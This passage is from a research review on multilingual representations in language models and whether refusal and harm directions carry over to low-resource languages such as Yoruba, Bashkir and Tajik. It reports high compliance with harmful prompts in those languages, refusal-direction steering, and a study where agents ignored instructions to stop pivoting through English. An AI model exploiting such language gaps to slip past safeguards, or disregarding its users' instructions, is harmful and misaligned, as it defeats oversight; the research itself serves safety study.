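Wendler and colleagues reject the strong claim that the model thinks in English. In the layers where the logit lens decodes English words, hidden states align only weakly with the tokens' output vectors, so the lens does not show most of their content. They propose that the middle layers hold concepts, and that in a model trained mostly on English these concepts lie closer to English words than to words in other languages.

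The lens can't distinguish well between these two accounts, because it can only return vocabulary entries. Suppose the model has a representation of flowers that isn't tied to any language. If nearly all the flowers in its training text were called "flower", that word's vector will probably be the best match, even though the model hasn't translated anything.

Tokenization may add to the effect. All the Chinese words in the experiment were single tokens, but only 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian ones were. When the task was to repeat a word, the probability of Chinese rose alongside that of English or faster, while in the other languages English rose first. Wendler and colleagues suspect that the detour through English is shorter when a language has its own tokens for whole words. Tokenizers split words in many low-resource languages into more pieces still, so finding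 English and no Yoruba in the middle layers would be weak evidence about whether the model represents Yoruba sentences properly.

The language the lens detects also changes with the training data. Wu, Yu and colleagues gave Llama-3 the openings of 1,000 Chinese Wikipedia texts. Between layers 17 and 31, the lens gave the English translation of the next token a higher probability than the Chinese token. In Baichuan-2, English text instead passed through a stage that was closer to Chinese. BLOOM had no clear dominant language in its middle layers. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) similarly finds that Qwen3 shifts to English tokens at an earlier layer than two models tuned for Japanese, although it warns that lens results are suggestive and not causal. The term "English pivot" is therefore slightly misleading, because models seem to be pulled towards whichever language dominated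 their training.

Some of this pull may affect the form of the output more than its meaning. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) measured the probability the lens gives to English function words (grammatical words such as "the" and "of"). When the target language was Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, this probability rose from 0.012 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22, then fell to 0.03 by layer 33. When the target was Russian, the probability of Cyrillic tokens stayed at or below 0.10 until layer 23 and reached 0.97 at layer 33. Activation patching located the changes at about the same layers. The paper's interpretation is that the model defaults at first to English and other well-resourced languages in Latin script, and commits to the target language later. Function words carry little content, so their appearance is poor evidence that the model is working out its answer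 in English.

### The case for and against a stronger pivot

There is better evidence that English has a special role. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) summarises a 2025 study by Schut and colleagues, in which Llama-3.1 passed concepts through an English-centred space and steering vectors learned in English transferred more robustly than those learned in other languages. It also notes that when languages conflict inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, English often prevails. That model's shared features tend to have stronger direct connections to English output words than to French or Chinese ones. English may therefore be the default output language of an otherwise shared space.

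By contrast, *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) tested models on questions in the original language and in English translation. GPT and Gemini models did better with the originals in every language tested, and Llama and Mistral models did so in most cases, with Arabic as an exception. The paper concludes that models rely on the input language for internal processing as well as for output. A model that already translated its input into English should lose little when given a translation, so the result is some evidence against an internal English stage. The gap does not rule out such a stage, because translation can lose details that matter for the answer.

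AI systems that write out their steps sometimes visibly pivot through English, meaning that they do the task in English before answering in another language. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) studied AI agents that could call a translation tool, and found that they translated tasks into English, planned in English and then answered. Taking the tool away from four models made their behaviour less consistent across languages after controlling for length, and the effect was larger for models that had used the tool more. When directly told to stop pivoting, two models ignored the instruction more than 99% of the time. The result is causal, but it concerns the text that agents write. A model could translate in its written steps because its training rewarded English planning, whatever its hidden states are like.

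Whether the shared space is neutral or leans towards English may not matter much for safety tools, because an English harm direction could work in either. A lean towards English might even help English-built tools, though they might then work less well in languages whose hidden states lie further from the English region.

### A shared middle without English

Nearly all the models discussed so far were trained mostly on one language, so their middle layers may share meaning only because representations of the other languages cluster around those of the dominant one. To test this, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained their own 12-layer models in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. They trained most of them on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese web text, with an English share between 20% and 90%, and one on equal parts French, German,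 Arabic and Chinese, with no English.

To see what the layers share, they trained cross-layer transcoders, which are simpler networks that reproduce a model's feed-forward computations using features, much as in the Claude study. For each feature f, they computed a multilingual score,

H(f) = −Σₗ pₗ log pₗ

where pₗ is the fraction of the feature's activity that occurs in language l. Dividing by the largest possible value puts the score between 0 and 1. With five languages, a feature that is active only in French scores 0, one divided equally between French and German scores 0.43, and one divided equally among all five scores 1. They then averaged the scores within each layer, giving more weight to features that are active more often.

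The average was low in the early layers, rose sharply in the middle and fell again towards the output. The model without English had the same curve, with its peak in layers 5 and 6. So shared representations in the middle layers do not depend on English or any dominant language. They may require a minimum number of layers, because the curve was flat in a model with only four.

Harrasse and colleagues call the shared middle layers an architectural property, but that is a rather strong claim to base on one model trained without English. Their score also measures how evenly a feature is used across languages, not whether it means the same thing in each, so a feature that responds to full stops would score close to 1. They partly address this by tracing which features contribute to particular completions, such as "seasons" after a prompt that names all four and ends with "are the four". The middle-layer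 features in these traces were also shared by several languages.

The model trained on 90% English is closer to real-world models, and it also shared meaning across languages in its middle layers. The other four languages made up 10% of its training text, or 2.5% each if divided evenly. That is still a large share by commercial standards. German, a well-resourced language, made up only 0.17% of Llama-2's training text, and Bashkir's share would be far smaller still.

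English did have some influence in these models. The overlap between other languages' features and English features grew from 77% to 84% as the English share increased. But the non-English languages overlapped more with each other, at 89%, which would be surprising if they were all connected through English.

The same study suggests why shared middle layers don't guarantee equal performance across languages. Although the tokenizer was trained on equal amounts of each language, it often split Arabic words into small fragments, which the model reassembled in layers up to the third. Further training on Arabic, German or Chinese changed the late layers most. A model may therefore have shared features for a meaning but reach them late, or connect them only weakly to words in the user's language. A probe on the middle layers would avoid the second problem but not the first.

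### Language identity remains in the middle layers

Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, conclude that these features are represented throughout the model. They took 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Spanish, Portuguese and French, and averaged the hidden states within each sentence in Llama 3.2 1B, a small model with 16 layers. In layers 1, 8 and 16, 98–99% of sentences were closest to the centroid of their own language. The clusters were somewhat less distinct in layer 8, but still clearly separate. In a further experiment with more than 200 languages, a classifier could also recover the language throughout the model.

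Martins and Dunn conclude that language, rather than content, dominates the organisation of every layer. This is compatible with Harrasse and colleagues' finding of the usual rise and fall of shared features in the same model, because a hidden state can have one component for the language and another for the meaning. In the earlier example with two requests, every point is closest to its own language's centroid, yet the points for the two languages form exactly the same shape. Martins and Dunn show that the language component is large in every layer, which does not mean that the meaning component is missing or differs between languages.

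Their result does rule out the stronger claim, common in this literature, that the middle layers are language-agnostic, meaning that they contain no trace of the language. *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* (2026) more carefully describes the separation between a text's meaning and its language as partial. The remaining language component could still make a probe's threshold unreliable, as in the earlier Tajik example.

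*Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective* (2026) raises a different objection. Most of this work examines how models represent single tokens, but languages could still differ in how a model represents the structure of an entire input. A model that activates the same features for "small" and "petit" may still represent the structure of a long request differently in English and French.

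### Which languages and texts the evidence covers

The main experiments used few languages and mostly short texts.

| Study | Models | Languages | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wendler and colleagues | Llama-2 (7B, 13B, 70B) | English, Chinese, German, French, Russian | Word lists and sentences with a gap |
| Wu, Yu and colleagues | Llama-2, Llama-3, Baichuan-2, BLOOM | English, Chinese, Spanish | Sentences and text openings |
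| Tezuka and Inoue | LLaMA3-8B, Aya Expanse 8B, Mistral-7B | English, Japanese, Korean, Dutch, Italian | Single sentences and questions |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller model | English, French, Chinese | Short prompts and paragraphs |
| Harrasse and colleagues | Own models of up to 178 million weights, Llama 3.2 1B | English, German, French, Arabic, Chinese | Sequences of 16 tokens and short prompts |

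No language in the table is low-resource by any usual definition. The first premise therefore has good support for languages such as French and Chinese, with Japanese and Korean as partial exceptions.

The inputs are short partly because the methods are limited. Anthropic notes that its technique captures only a fraction of the model's computation even on simple prompts, and that people need a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of tens of words. Real harmful requests can run to several pages, mix languages or reveal their purpose only at the end, so a match between two versions of "the opposite of small" is weak evidence about such requests.

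Model size is less of a worry, though the evidence is thin. Much of the 2026 work uses small models, and Harrasse and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold above 10 billion weights. *LinguaMap* finds high cosine similarity in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B too, near 0.99 between English and Spanish or French but just under 0.9 between English and Hindi. The largest open model in the table is Llama-2 70B, released in 2023. Its three phases match those of the smaller versions, and Wu, Yu and colleagues also report very similar trends at 70B and at 7B or 8B. Only the developers can run these tests on the largest commercial models, because outside researchers cannot access the hidden states.

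## How far convergence reaches low-resource languages

The evidence for shared middle layers comes almost entirely from languages with plenty of text, so the second premise, that low-resource languages converge too, needs separate evidence. Few studies test it directly, and whether it holds depends largely on what causes convergence. If the cause is training one model on many languages at once, a language with a tiny share of the training text may converge only a little. Another possibility is that languages converge because people everywhere write about the same things, such as food, money and illness, in which case any language with enough text should converge.

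### Models trained separately

Zhou and colleagues tested the second explanation by removing joint training. They used the Goldfish models, small language models that were each trained on a single language. These models share an architecture but no weights, vocabulary or training text. The test covered nine languages, most of them high-resource, which form 36 pairs.

On FLORES, a standard collection of translated sentences, the last-layer CKA averaged 0.78 for true translations and 0.17 for shuffled pairs. True translations scored higher for every language pair and at every layer. An audit found at most 0.1% English in any of the other languages' training data, so English text there probably doesn't explain the result. The result also held for five larger models of about a billion weights, which different research groups had built for English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian. Their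 CKA averaged 0.71 for true translations and 0.18 for shuffled pairs.

The rotation test worked best in the middle layers, where English–French retrieval reached 98.1%. In the patching test on capital cities, the rotated English hidden state made the matching capital more likely in 66–85% of cases, depending on the receiving model's language (French, German, Spanish, Japanese or Chinese). Hidden states from the receiving model itself did so in 76–98% of cases, and random vectors in about 50%. The rotation was fitted to whole sentences, not to questions about capitals.

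So models can converge without joint training, and the content of the text is probably a large part of the cause. But without the rotation, the English hidden states did clearly worse than chance. Joint training may matter mainly because it puts the languages' hidden states in roughly the same position, so no rotation is needed.

The amount of text was one of two things that affected how well the separate models matched. CKA rose at each step from 5 MB per language to 10, 100 and 1,000 MB. Model size also increased between 10 and 100 MB, but it stayed the same in the other two steps.

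The second factor was syntactic distance, a measure of how much two languages' grammars differ, taken from a database of language features. It was the best single predictor of CKA, with a correlation of −0.64. English and German had a CKA of 0.82, while Chinese and Arabic had 0.64. The 36 pairs come from only nine languages, so this is weaker evidence than 36 independent pairs would be. Still, it suggests that representations may converge less for languages that have little text and are grammatically far from English.

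Zhou and colleagues also paired English with four languages they class as low-resource. The table shows CKA at the middle layer. The last column is CKA minus the shuffled score, rescaled so that a perfect match is still 1. This is a rough version of the correction by Gröger and colleagues.

| Language | Script | True translations | Shuffled pairs | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagalog | Latin | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
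| Swahili | Latin | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Northern Uzbek | Latin | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| Amharic | Ethiopic | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.68 |

By the same calculation, French scores 0.82 and Chinese 0.77 at the last layer. Tagalog and Swahili score about the same as Chinese, and only Amharic scores clearly lower. This is the best evidence that nothing about low-resource languages themselves prevents convergence. The evidence is limited to CKA, though, because Zhou and colleagues did not run the rotation or patching tests on these four languages.

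### A small share of a large model

The Goldfish models had advantages that low-resource languages rarely get. Each of the four languages had about 1,000 MB of text, or roughly 150 million words in Latin script, which is around 30 times the cutoff below which Zamir and colleagues call a language "extreme-low-resource". Each language also had its own model and tokenizer. In a commercial model, Amharic is a tiny fraction of the training text and shares the weights and vocabulary with English and many other languages.

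Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues (2024), in *MEXA*, developed a way to measure convergence with English inside such models. For n sentences and their translations, let cᵢⱼ be the cosine similarity between English sentence j and sentence i in the other language. The score is

μ = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[cᵢᵢ > max over j ≠ i of (cᵢⱼ, cⱼᵢ)]

The bracket equals 1 if a sentence and its translation are more similar to each other than either is to any other sentence, and 0 otherwise. With 100 sentences, a random pair would pass about 0.5% of the time. Because the test needs so few sentences, Kargaran and colleagues could apply it to 204 language-script combinations in FLORES and 1,401 in a collection of Bible translations.

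Across languages, these scores had an average correlation of 0.90 with performance on reading comprehension, exam questions and science questions in nine models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo families. So convergence with English varies widely, and models tend to perform worse in languages with less of it. All nine models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may cover more languages well.

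More recent studies find that the amount of text in a language still matters. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that the direction representing a model's assistant persona was longer and better aligned in better-resourced languages. The correlation between alignment and resource level was 0.83 in Gemma 2 27B and 0.48 in Llama 3.3 70B. If a harm direction behaves the same way, the scores of harmful and harmless requests would be closer together in a low-resource language, and a threshold set on English could fall outside the range of both.

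Model outputs show a similar gradient. *M-GATE* (2026) tested translation into 29 languages and found that quality correlated at 0.86 with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl. On a scale from 0 to 1, German scored 0.88, while Fijian, Quechua and Guarani scored about 0.3. Translating into Quechua requires writing it as well as understanding it, so the low score may exaggerate how badly the middle layers represent Quechua input.

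If a language is poorly aligned with English but well aligned with another language, a developer could build a tool in that other language instead. *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment* (2026) suggests that such cases are uncommon. In Qwen3-14B, a language's alignment with English correlated with its average alignment with other languages at 0.82 to 0.98, depending on the measure. But a language with a low average could still be well aligned with one close relative, as Luxembourgish might be with German.

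### Words in fragments

Tokenization can limit how much a language benefits from shared representations. A word that is a single token enters the first layer with its own vector. An Amharic word may be split into nine tokens, none of which carries the word's meaning, so the early layers have to combine them before the middle layers can map the word to a shared representation. The model learns these combinations from examples, and a low-resource language provides few.

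von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026), in *Alignment without Transfer*, isolated the tokenizer's part in this. They trained 39 models of a billion weights, either on one language or on English plus German, French, Arabic or Chinese. All tokenizers had a vocabulary of about 64,000 entries, but they divided it among 419, 20, five or two languages. The more languages a tokenizer covered, the fewer entries each one had and the more pieces its words were split into.

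Languages converged earlier in the model when each had a larger share of the vocabulary. In the English–German models, the score from Kargaran and colleagues first reached 0.90 at layer 13 of 16 when the vocabulary covered 419 languages, and at layers 12, 11 and 10 when it covered 20, five and two. Most of the benefit was in the first half of the model, and later layers scored high even with the 419-language vocabulary. The trend was less regular for Chinese, possibly because a small set of characters already covers most Chinese text.

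A developer would probably place a probe at the layer where it works best in English, but at that layer the model may still be combining word fragments in a language that the tokenizer splits heavily. Moving the probe a few layers later might help, although von Rad and colleagues did not test any safety tools. The delay could be longer for real low-resource languages, because the bilingual models had up to 15 billion tokens of text in each language from which to learn how the fragments fit together.

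Giving a language a larger share of the vocabulary also led the model to share more facts across languages. For each fact, von Rad and colleagues switched off the 100 neurons that mattered most for it in one language and measured the damage to the answer in the other. They divided this by the damage from switching off the second language's own neurons, after subtracting the effect of neurons for unrelated facts. A ratio of 1 would mean that the model relies on the same neurons equally in both languages. The ratio rose from 0.34 with the 419-language vocabulary to 0.56 with a two-language vocabulary for French, and from 0.10 to 0.33 for Arabic. Even with the best tokenizer, the model stored much of its factual knowledge separately for Arabic and English.

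### When shared concepts form

A language with little text might also miss out on shared concepts if models only begin to share them across languages late in training, after seeing a great deal of every language. Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) examined this in *When Meanings Meet*, using 26 saved versions of EuroLLM-1.7B, a European model trained on 4 trillion tokens.

One study used activation patching on single words. For example, the researchers would average the model's hidden states for "mill" as it translated the word between several pairs of languages, such as Polish to Spanish, then insert that average while the model translated "skirt" from Estonian to English. If the model wrote "mill", the average must have carried the concept without being tied to the languages it came from.

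This worked early in training. At most checkpoints and for most language pairs, the model produced the inserted word at least as accurately as it translated the same word normally. Even at the start, hidden states taken only from English were not much better than those averaged over other languages. The model therefore does not seem to have a long stage of separate concepts for each language before they merge.

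Languages with a larger share of the training text connected better to the shared concepts. English made up half of the text for most of training, French and Spanish about 6% each, and Estonian and Finnish about 1% each. Inserted concepts improved accuracy most when the output was in English, less in Chinese and least in Russian. The model mostly failed to translate Swahili and Welsh, which were not in its training data. It did fairly well on Cantonese, which was also absent, and Körner and colleagues attribute this to the language's similarity to Mandarin. A low-resource language related to a high-resource one may therefore get some convergence without much training text of its own.

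Even the smallest languages in the training data were not scarce, at about 40 billion tokens each (1% of 4 trillion). The study includes no language with between zero and 40 billion tokens, the range where most low-resource languages in a commercial model would be.

Rare words are another weak point. After patching, the model often failed to produce words for the least frequent concepts, and in French and Spanish it did worse on these words than with normal translation. Harmful requests can depend on an unusual chemical name or a slang term, so a model may represent these requests less well than its convergence on everyday vocabulary suggests.

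### Whether parallel sentences help

Developers often add parallel sentences to the training text, hoping to encourage shared representations across languages. Körner and colleagues conclude that a fairly small amount of multi-aligned data, in which the same sentence exists in many languages, helps. EuroLLM's parallel data at first consisted mainly of translations to and from English. Its developers switched to multi-aligned data for the last 10% of training, and word translation then improved, especially for Polish, Russian, Finnish and Estonian.

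*On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* reaches a nearly opposite conclusion. Its four Finnish–English models had 1.4 billion weights each and trained on 200 billion tokens, of which 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% were paired translations. All four took 5% of their text from translation collections, whether paired or not, so differences in subject matter could not explain the results. By the end, the models had nearly the same alignment, and each peaked at about 0.7 on a correlation measure that ignores linear differences between languages. Paired translations seemed to speed up sharing during the first 20,000 of some 95,000 training steps, and they slightly reduced the number of neurons specific to one language.

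The two results are compatible. EuroLLM had parallel data throughout, and its last phase changed only the kind, while the Finnish–English study compared training with and without parallel data. With only two languages, that study could not test multi-aligned data. The studies also measured different outcomes. Parallel sentences give a model direct practice at translating words, so it could improve at that without its middle-layer representations becoming more alike across languages.

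The evidence from EuroLLM is also weaker than it looks. When its developers made the switch, they also raised the share of high-quality text such as books and Wikipedia from 9% to 34.4% and cut English from 50% to 32.5%. Either change could have helped Estonian without any new translations. The Finnish–English study is better controlled, and it is fairly good evidence that parallel data adds little when a language has tens of billions of tokens. It is much weaker evidence for a language with a thousandth as many tokens, where a few thousand good translations might be a large part of the model's training data in that language.

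How a model is trained on translations may also matter. *Bridging Linguistic Gaps* (2026) found that ordinary next-word training made Llama models better at predicting text in each language but improved alignment between languages inconsistently, even with bilingual text. Alignment improved more when the model had to predict a translation from a single vector representing the original sentence. But the paper's example of a low-resource language is Czech, which has far more text than most languages called low-resource.

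For many languages, the main obstacle is finding correctly labelled translations. Philippy and colleagues ran a language identifier on the Luxembourgish half of several English–Luxembourgish collections. It classed 0.77% of the segments in WikiMatrix as another language, 21.39% in NLLB, 70.05% in KDE4 and 99.42% in CCMatrix. They got good parallel sentences from a Luxembourgish news site, but only with a method built for that site, which matched articles published within three days of each other before matching sentences. This curated data substantially improved alignment for Luxembourgish, which fits the idea that translations help most where other text is scarce.

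### From alignment to usefulness

Bringing a language's hidden states closer to those for English should make tools built in English work better in that language, but the evidence is mixed.

In *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026) tested whether aligning languages more closely improves transfer between them. They used XLM-R, a small multilingual encoder, which reads text and produces hidden states but does not write replies. They trained it to align either German with English, or Kazakh with English, Japanese or Korean, using up to 100,000 sentence pairs. They aligned whole sentences in some versions, tokens in others, and both in the rest. They then trained each version on English examples of two tasks, sorting sentences by topic and labelling words by part of speech, and tested it in nine other languages.

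| What the English examples trained | Task | Accuracy without alignment | Change with sentence-level alignment | Change with token-level alignment alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | Topics | 0.88 | −0.01 to +0.01 | −0.04 to −0.02 |
| Whole model | Word classes | 0.72 | 0.00 to +0.04 | −0.03 to +0.01 |
| Final classifier only | Topics | 0.72 | +0.10 to +0.15 | −0.20 to −0.06 |
| Final classifier only | Word classes | 0.63 | −0.04 to +0.07 | −0.09 to +0.01 |

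When training on the English examples changed the whole model, alignment made almost no difference. Veitsman and colleagues explain this by comparing gradients, the directions in which each kind of training pushes the model's weights. For word classes, the task gradient was often at right angles to the alignment gradient or opposed to it, so learning the task could undo some of the alignment. For topics, the two gradients pointed in more similar directions.

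The third row is the most relevant to probes, because a final classifier on fixed hidden states is in effect a probe. Its results are more encouraging than a reader would expect from the paper's title. Every version with sentence-level alignment gained at least 10 percentage points on topic classification, and the best came within a point of the fully trained model. Aligning only tokens made the classifier much worse. So alignment can help a probe a great deal if it is done at the same level of text as the task, at least in one small encoder and for a simple property like topic. Safety training changes the whole model, so it is closer to the first two rows.

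This can be consistent with the correlation of 0.90 that Kargaran and colleagues found between alignment and performance. They compared different languages, and languages with more text tend to have both better alignment and better results. Veitsman and colleagues changed alignment while the model's original training text stayed the same. A low alignment score can therefore be a good warning that a model performs poorly in a language, even if raising the score would not fix that.

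The tokenizer experiment separated the two in another way. For each language pair, von Rad and colleagues compared a bilingual model with a monolingual one that had seen the same amount of the target language:

transfer = (L_mono − L_bi) / L_mono

L is the error in predicting target-language text, so a positive value means that adding English helped. French benefited the most, German was roughly unaffected, and Arabic and Chinese did slightly worse. This order was the same for all four vocabularies, although alignment differed substantially between them. Sharing a script with English seems to matter for reasons beyond tokenization, but with only two languages per group, this could equally reflect something else about Arabic and Chinese. "Transfer" here means only better text prediction, so an English harm probe could work in Arabic even if English text did nothing to improve the model's Arabic.

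All the languages in that experiment are high-resource. For low-resource languages, *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) reports that further training hardly changed Qwen3 1.7B's scores on a multiple-choice exam in African languages, with or without loss terms meant to improve the geometry of its hidden states. The scores stayed between 26% and 34%, while guessing would get about 25%. The model may be too small to know the answers, however its hidden states are arranged.

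Large commercial models are noticeably less fluent in Luxembourgish than in neighbouring languages and often confuse it with German, despite good conditions for transfer. Luxembourgish is closely related to German, borrows heavily from French, uses the Latin script and has state support and an active online press. Philippy and colleagues argue that it is close to a best case for transfer to a low-resource language, though they acknowledge that this is an assumption.

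The task also affected how much transferred. A common way to sort texts by topic without labelled examples is to train a model on inference, which means judging whether one sentence follows from another, and then use it to judge whether "This text is about politics" follows from the text. For Luxembourgish, this worked worse than training on synonyms and translations from a dictionary, whether the inference examples were in Luxembourgish, German, English or French. Philippy and colleagues suggest that inference required more understanding of Luxembourgish than the model had. An English-built detector might fail first on requests that only imply their purpose, because recognising them is closer to inference, while recognising an openly violent request may be as easy as matching synonyms.

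They recommend a few quick checks before relying on transfer: how badly the tokenizer fragments text in the language, whether the model gives similar representations to sentences with similar meanings, and whether it mistakes the language for another. A safety developer could run all three without any harmful prompts in the language. Bad results would be a strong reason to distrust English-built tools there. Even if the results were good, the model might not represent harm in that language as it does in English.

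## Whether harm and refusal are represented alike across languages

A model might answer a harmful request in Tajik because it can't process the language well enough to represent what the request means. It might represent the topic, such as a poison, but not that the request is harmful. Or it might represent the request as harmful and answer anyway. Counting refusals doesn't distinguish these cases, but they need different remedies. A model that processes Tajik poorly needs more Tajik training text, while one that represents the harm but doesn't refuse may need only a small correction to its existing computation.

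The third premise is that models represent harm and refusal alike across languages. Even in English, a model can represent the two separately. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that hidden states at the end of the user's request cluster by whether the request is harmful, while those at the fixed tokens that chat software adds after it cluster by whether the model refuses. These groupings do not always correlate strongly. Steering a model along the harmfulness and refusal directions also had opposite effects in a task designed to tell them apart, so the difference is causal as well.

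### The refusal direction

Most studies of refusal across languages use a method that Arditi and colleagues developed for English in 2024. They compute the refusal direction,

r = μ(H) − μ(S)

Here μ(H) is the average hidden state for a set of harmful requests at one layer and one token position, and μ(S) is the average for harmless requests at the same layer and position. Adding r to a model's hidden states makes the model refuse more often, and removing r makes it refuse less often, so the direction plays a causal part in refusal.

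Despite its name, r contains every average difference between the two sets. In PolyRefuse, the harmful prompts come from collections written to test safeguards, and the harmless ones come from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. r therefore also includes differences in topic, tone and length.

The direction also depends on how often the model refuses. Suppose that harm adds a vector a to the hidden state, that refusing adds a vector b, and that the model never refuses harmless requests. If it refuses a share p of the harmful ones, then

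r = a + p·b

If p is 0.95 in one language and 0.08 in another, the two directions differ even if a and b are identical in both. When a and b are at right angles, the cosine between the two directions is 0.78 if a and b are equally long and 0.54 if b is three times as long as a. Low similarity between refusal directions is therefore weak evidence that a model represents harm differently in the two languages.

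### Fourteen languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested several open models on 572 harmful prompts in each of 14 languages. They translated the answers into English and used WildGuard to decide whether the model had refused. The table shows compliance rates in percent for three models and seven of the languages. In the other seven, the rates ranged from 1.0% to 16.3%.

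| Model | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Japanese | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9 | 3.5 | 11.9 | 10.0 | 25.0 | 29.2 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.6 | 13.5 | 14.9 | 21.0 | 22.2 | 23.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 5.4 | 7.9 | 56.6 |

They then computed a refusal direction for each language from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. In all three models, the directions were roughly parallel across languages, and they were most similar around the layers where they affected refusal most. Adding the English direction to Gemma's hidden states reduced compliance to 0% in most languages. In Yoruba, compliance fell from just under 60% to 28%. Directions from German and Thai had similar effects.

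This is good evidence that the 13 better-resourced languages share a refusal mechanism. The evidence is weaker for Yoruba, the only clearly low-resource language in the set. Wang and colleagues dropped harmful prompts that the model was unlikely to refuse before computing each direction, which reduces the problem with p described above. But in a language where a model rarely refuses, this filtering leaves few prompts to average. Directions computed from Yoruba transferred poorly to most other languages.

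If the directions are parallel, why do the models comply so much more often in Yoruba? Wang and colleagues suggest that models separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly outside English. They measure this with the silhouette score. For each prompt, let a be its average distance to the other prompts in its own group and b its average distance to the prompts in the other group. Its score is

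s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The average over all prompts is near 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and near 0 when they overlap.

| Model | English | German | Thai | Chinese | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

English has the highest silhouette score in each model, but the scores don't explain why the models comply with so many harmful requests in Yoruba. In Llama, harmful and harmless prompts are better separated in Yoruba than in German by this measure, yet the model complies with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Qwen shows the same reversal. Wang and colleagues reply that the harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact group, which raises the score even though the two groups are not far apart. They may be right,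 but then the silhouette score is a poor measure of the separation that matters for refusal. It also doesn't measure where the groups lie relative to English, so Yoruba could score well even if its harmful and harmless prompts formed two distinct groups that both lay where the model puts harmless English prompts.

Some of the Yoruba compliance may not be a safety failure, because bad translation may have removed the harmful meaning from some prompts. Wang and colleagues translated the prompts back into English and compared them with the originals. Yoruba scored 72 out of 100 for similarity of meaning, while the ten other languages they checked scored between 82 and 91.

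### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Ivanova repeated the procedure on Qwen2.5-14B with three new languages, using English and Yoruba for comparison.

| Language | Compliance | Separation (silhouette score) | Compliance after adding the English direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 | – |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 | 1% |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 | – |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 | 41% |
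| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 | 43% |

In this model, separation generally falls as compliance rises, as Wang and colleagues' explanation predicts. The differences between languages are larger than chance variation between prompts would produce, except between Bashkir and Tajik, whose 95% intervals meet at 0.061. These intervals don't account for translation errors or differences between models. Yoruba, for example, scores 0.085 in this model and 0.288 in the 7B version of Qwen2.5.

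Adding the English refusal direction to Qwen about halved its compliance in Bashkir and Tajik. An English vector can therefore trigger refusal in Tajik, so some of the mechanism must be shared. But the vector supplies the signal that the model failed to produce from the Tajik text, and adding a refusal direction can also make a model refuse harmless requests. This result is not evidence that Qwen recognises harm in Tajik.

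The refusal directions diverged more than in the earlier study. At layer 30, which Ivanova used because the English direction worked best there, only Belarusian was closely aligned with English. The cosine between Bashkir and English was about −0.01. But Bashkir aligned best with English at layers 35 to 40, and Tajik at layers 20 to 25, so a test at layer 30 alone would miss both. Bashkir's later peak could be the kind of delay that von Rad and colleagues found when a tokenizer splits words into many pieces, but that can't explain why Tajik peaks earlier than English. Each peak is also the highest value across many layers, so it needs a comparison with shuffled labels before it counts as strong evidence.

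Belarusian may do well because it is closely related to Russian, which has far more text. Even if so, being related to a larger language is not enough on its own, because Tajik had the highest compliance of all despite being largely mutually intelligible with Persian. Tajik is written in Cyrillic script, while Persian uses Arabic script.

Poor translations might partly explain the link in Ivanova's results between higher compliance and harmful prompts being harder to separate from harmless ones, because they could cause both. No native speakers of the three languages checked the machine translations. Ivanova checked them using her fluent Russian and some knowledge of Turkish and Persian, and she is least confident about Bashkir.

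### Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts from Do-Not-Answer, an English set of questions that a model should decline. Native speakers corrected every prompt, which avoided much of the translation problem. They also rewrote each harmful prompt in more natural local language, so each has a literal and a localised version.

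For each language, they subtracted the average hidden state of harmless texts from that of the harmful prompts, as in the formula for r. They then measured how much of the English direction this vector contains:

R = 100 × (r_en · r_lang) / (r_en · r_en)

In Llama 3.1 8B, the literal Swahili prompts gave r_en · r_lang = 4.73 and r_en · r_en = 17.32. Dividing the first by the second gives R = 27%, and R was 28% with the localised prompts. In the other 11 combinations of language and model (Llama, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B), R was between −8% and 9%.

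R equals the cosine between the vectors multiplied by the ratio of their lengths. For Swahili in Llama, the cosine is 0.46 and the Swahili vector is about 0.59 times as long as the English one, so R is 0.46 × 0.59 = 0.27. At that length, even a Swahili vector that pointed exactly the same way as the English one would score only 59%. The difference in length matters less than the difference in direction, because a developer can compensate for length by moving a threshold.

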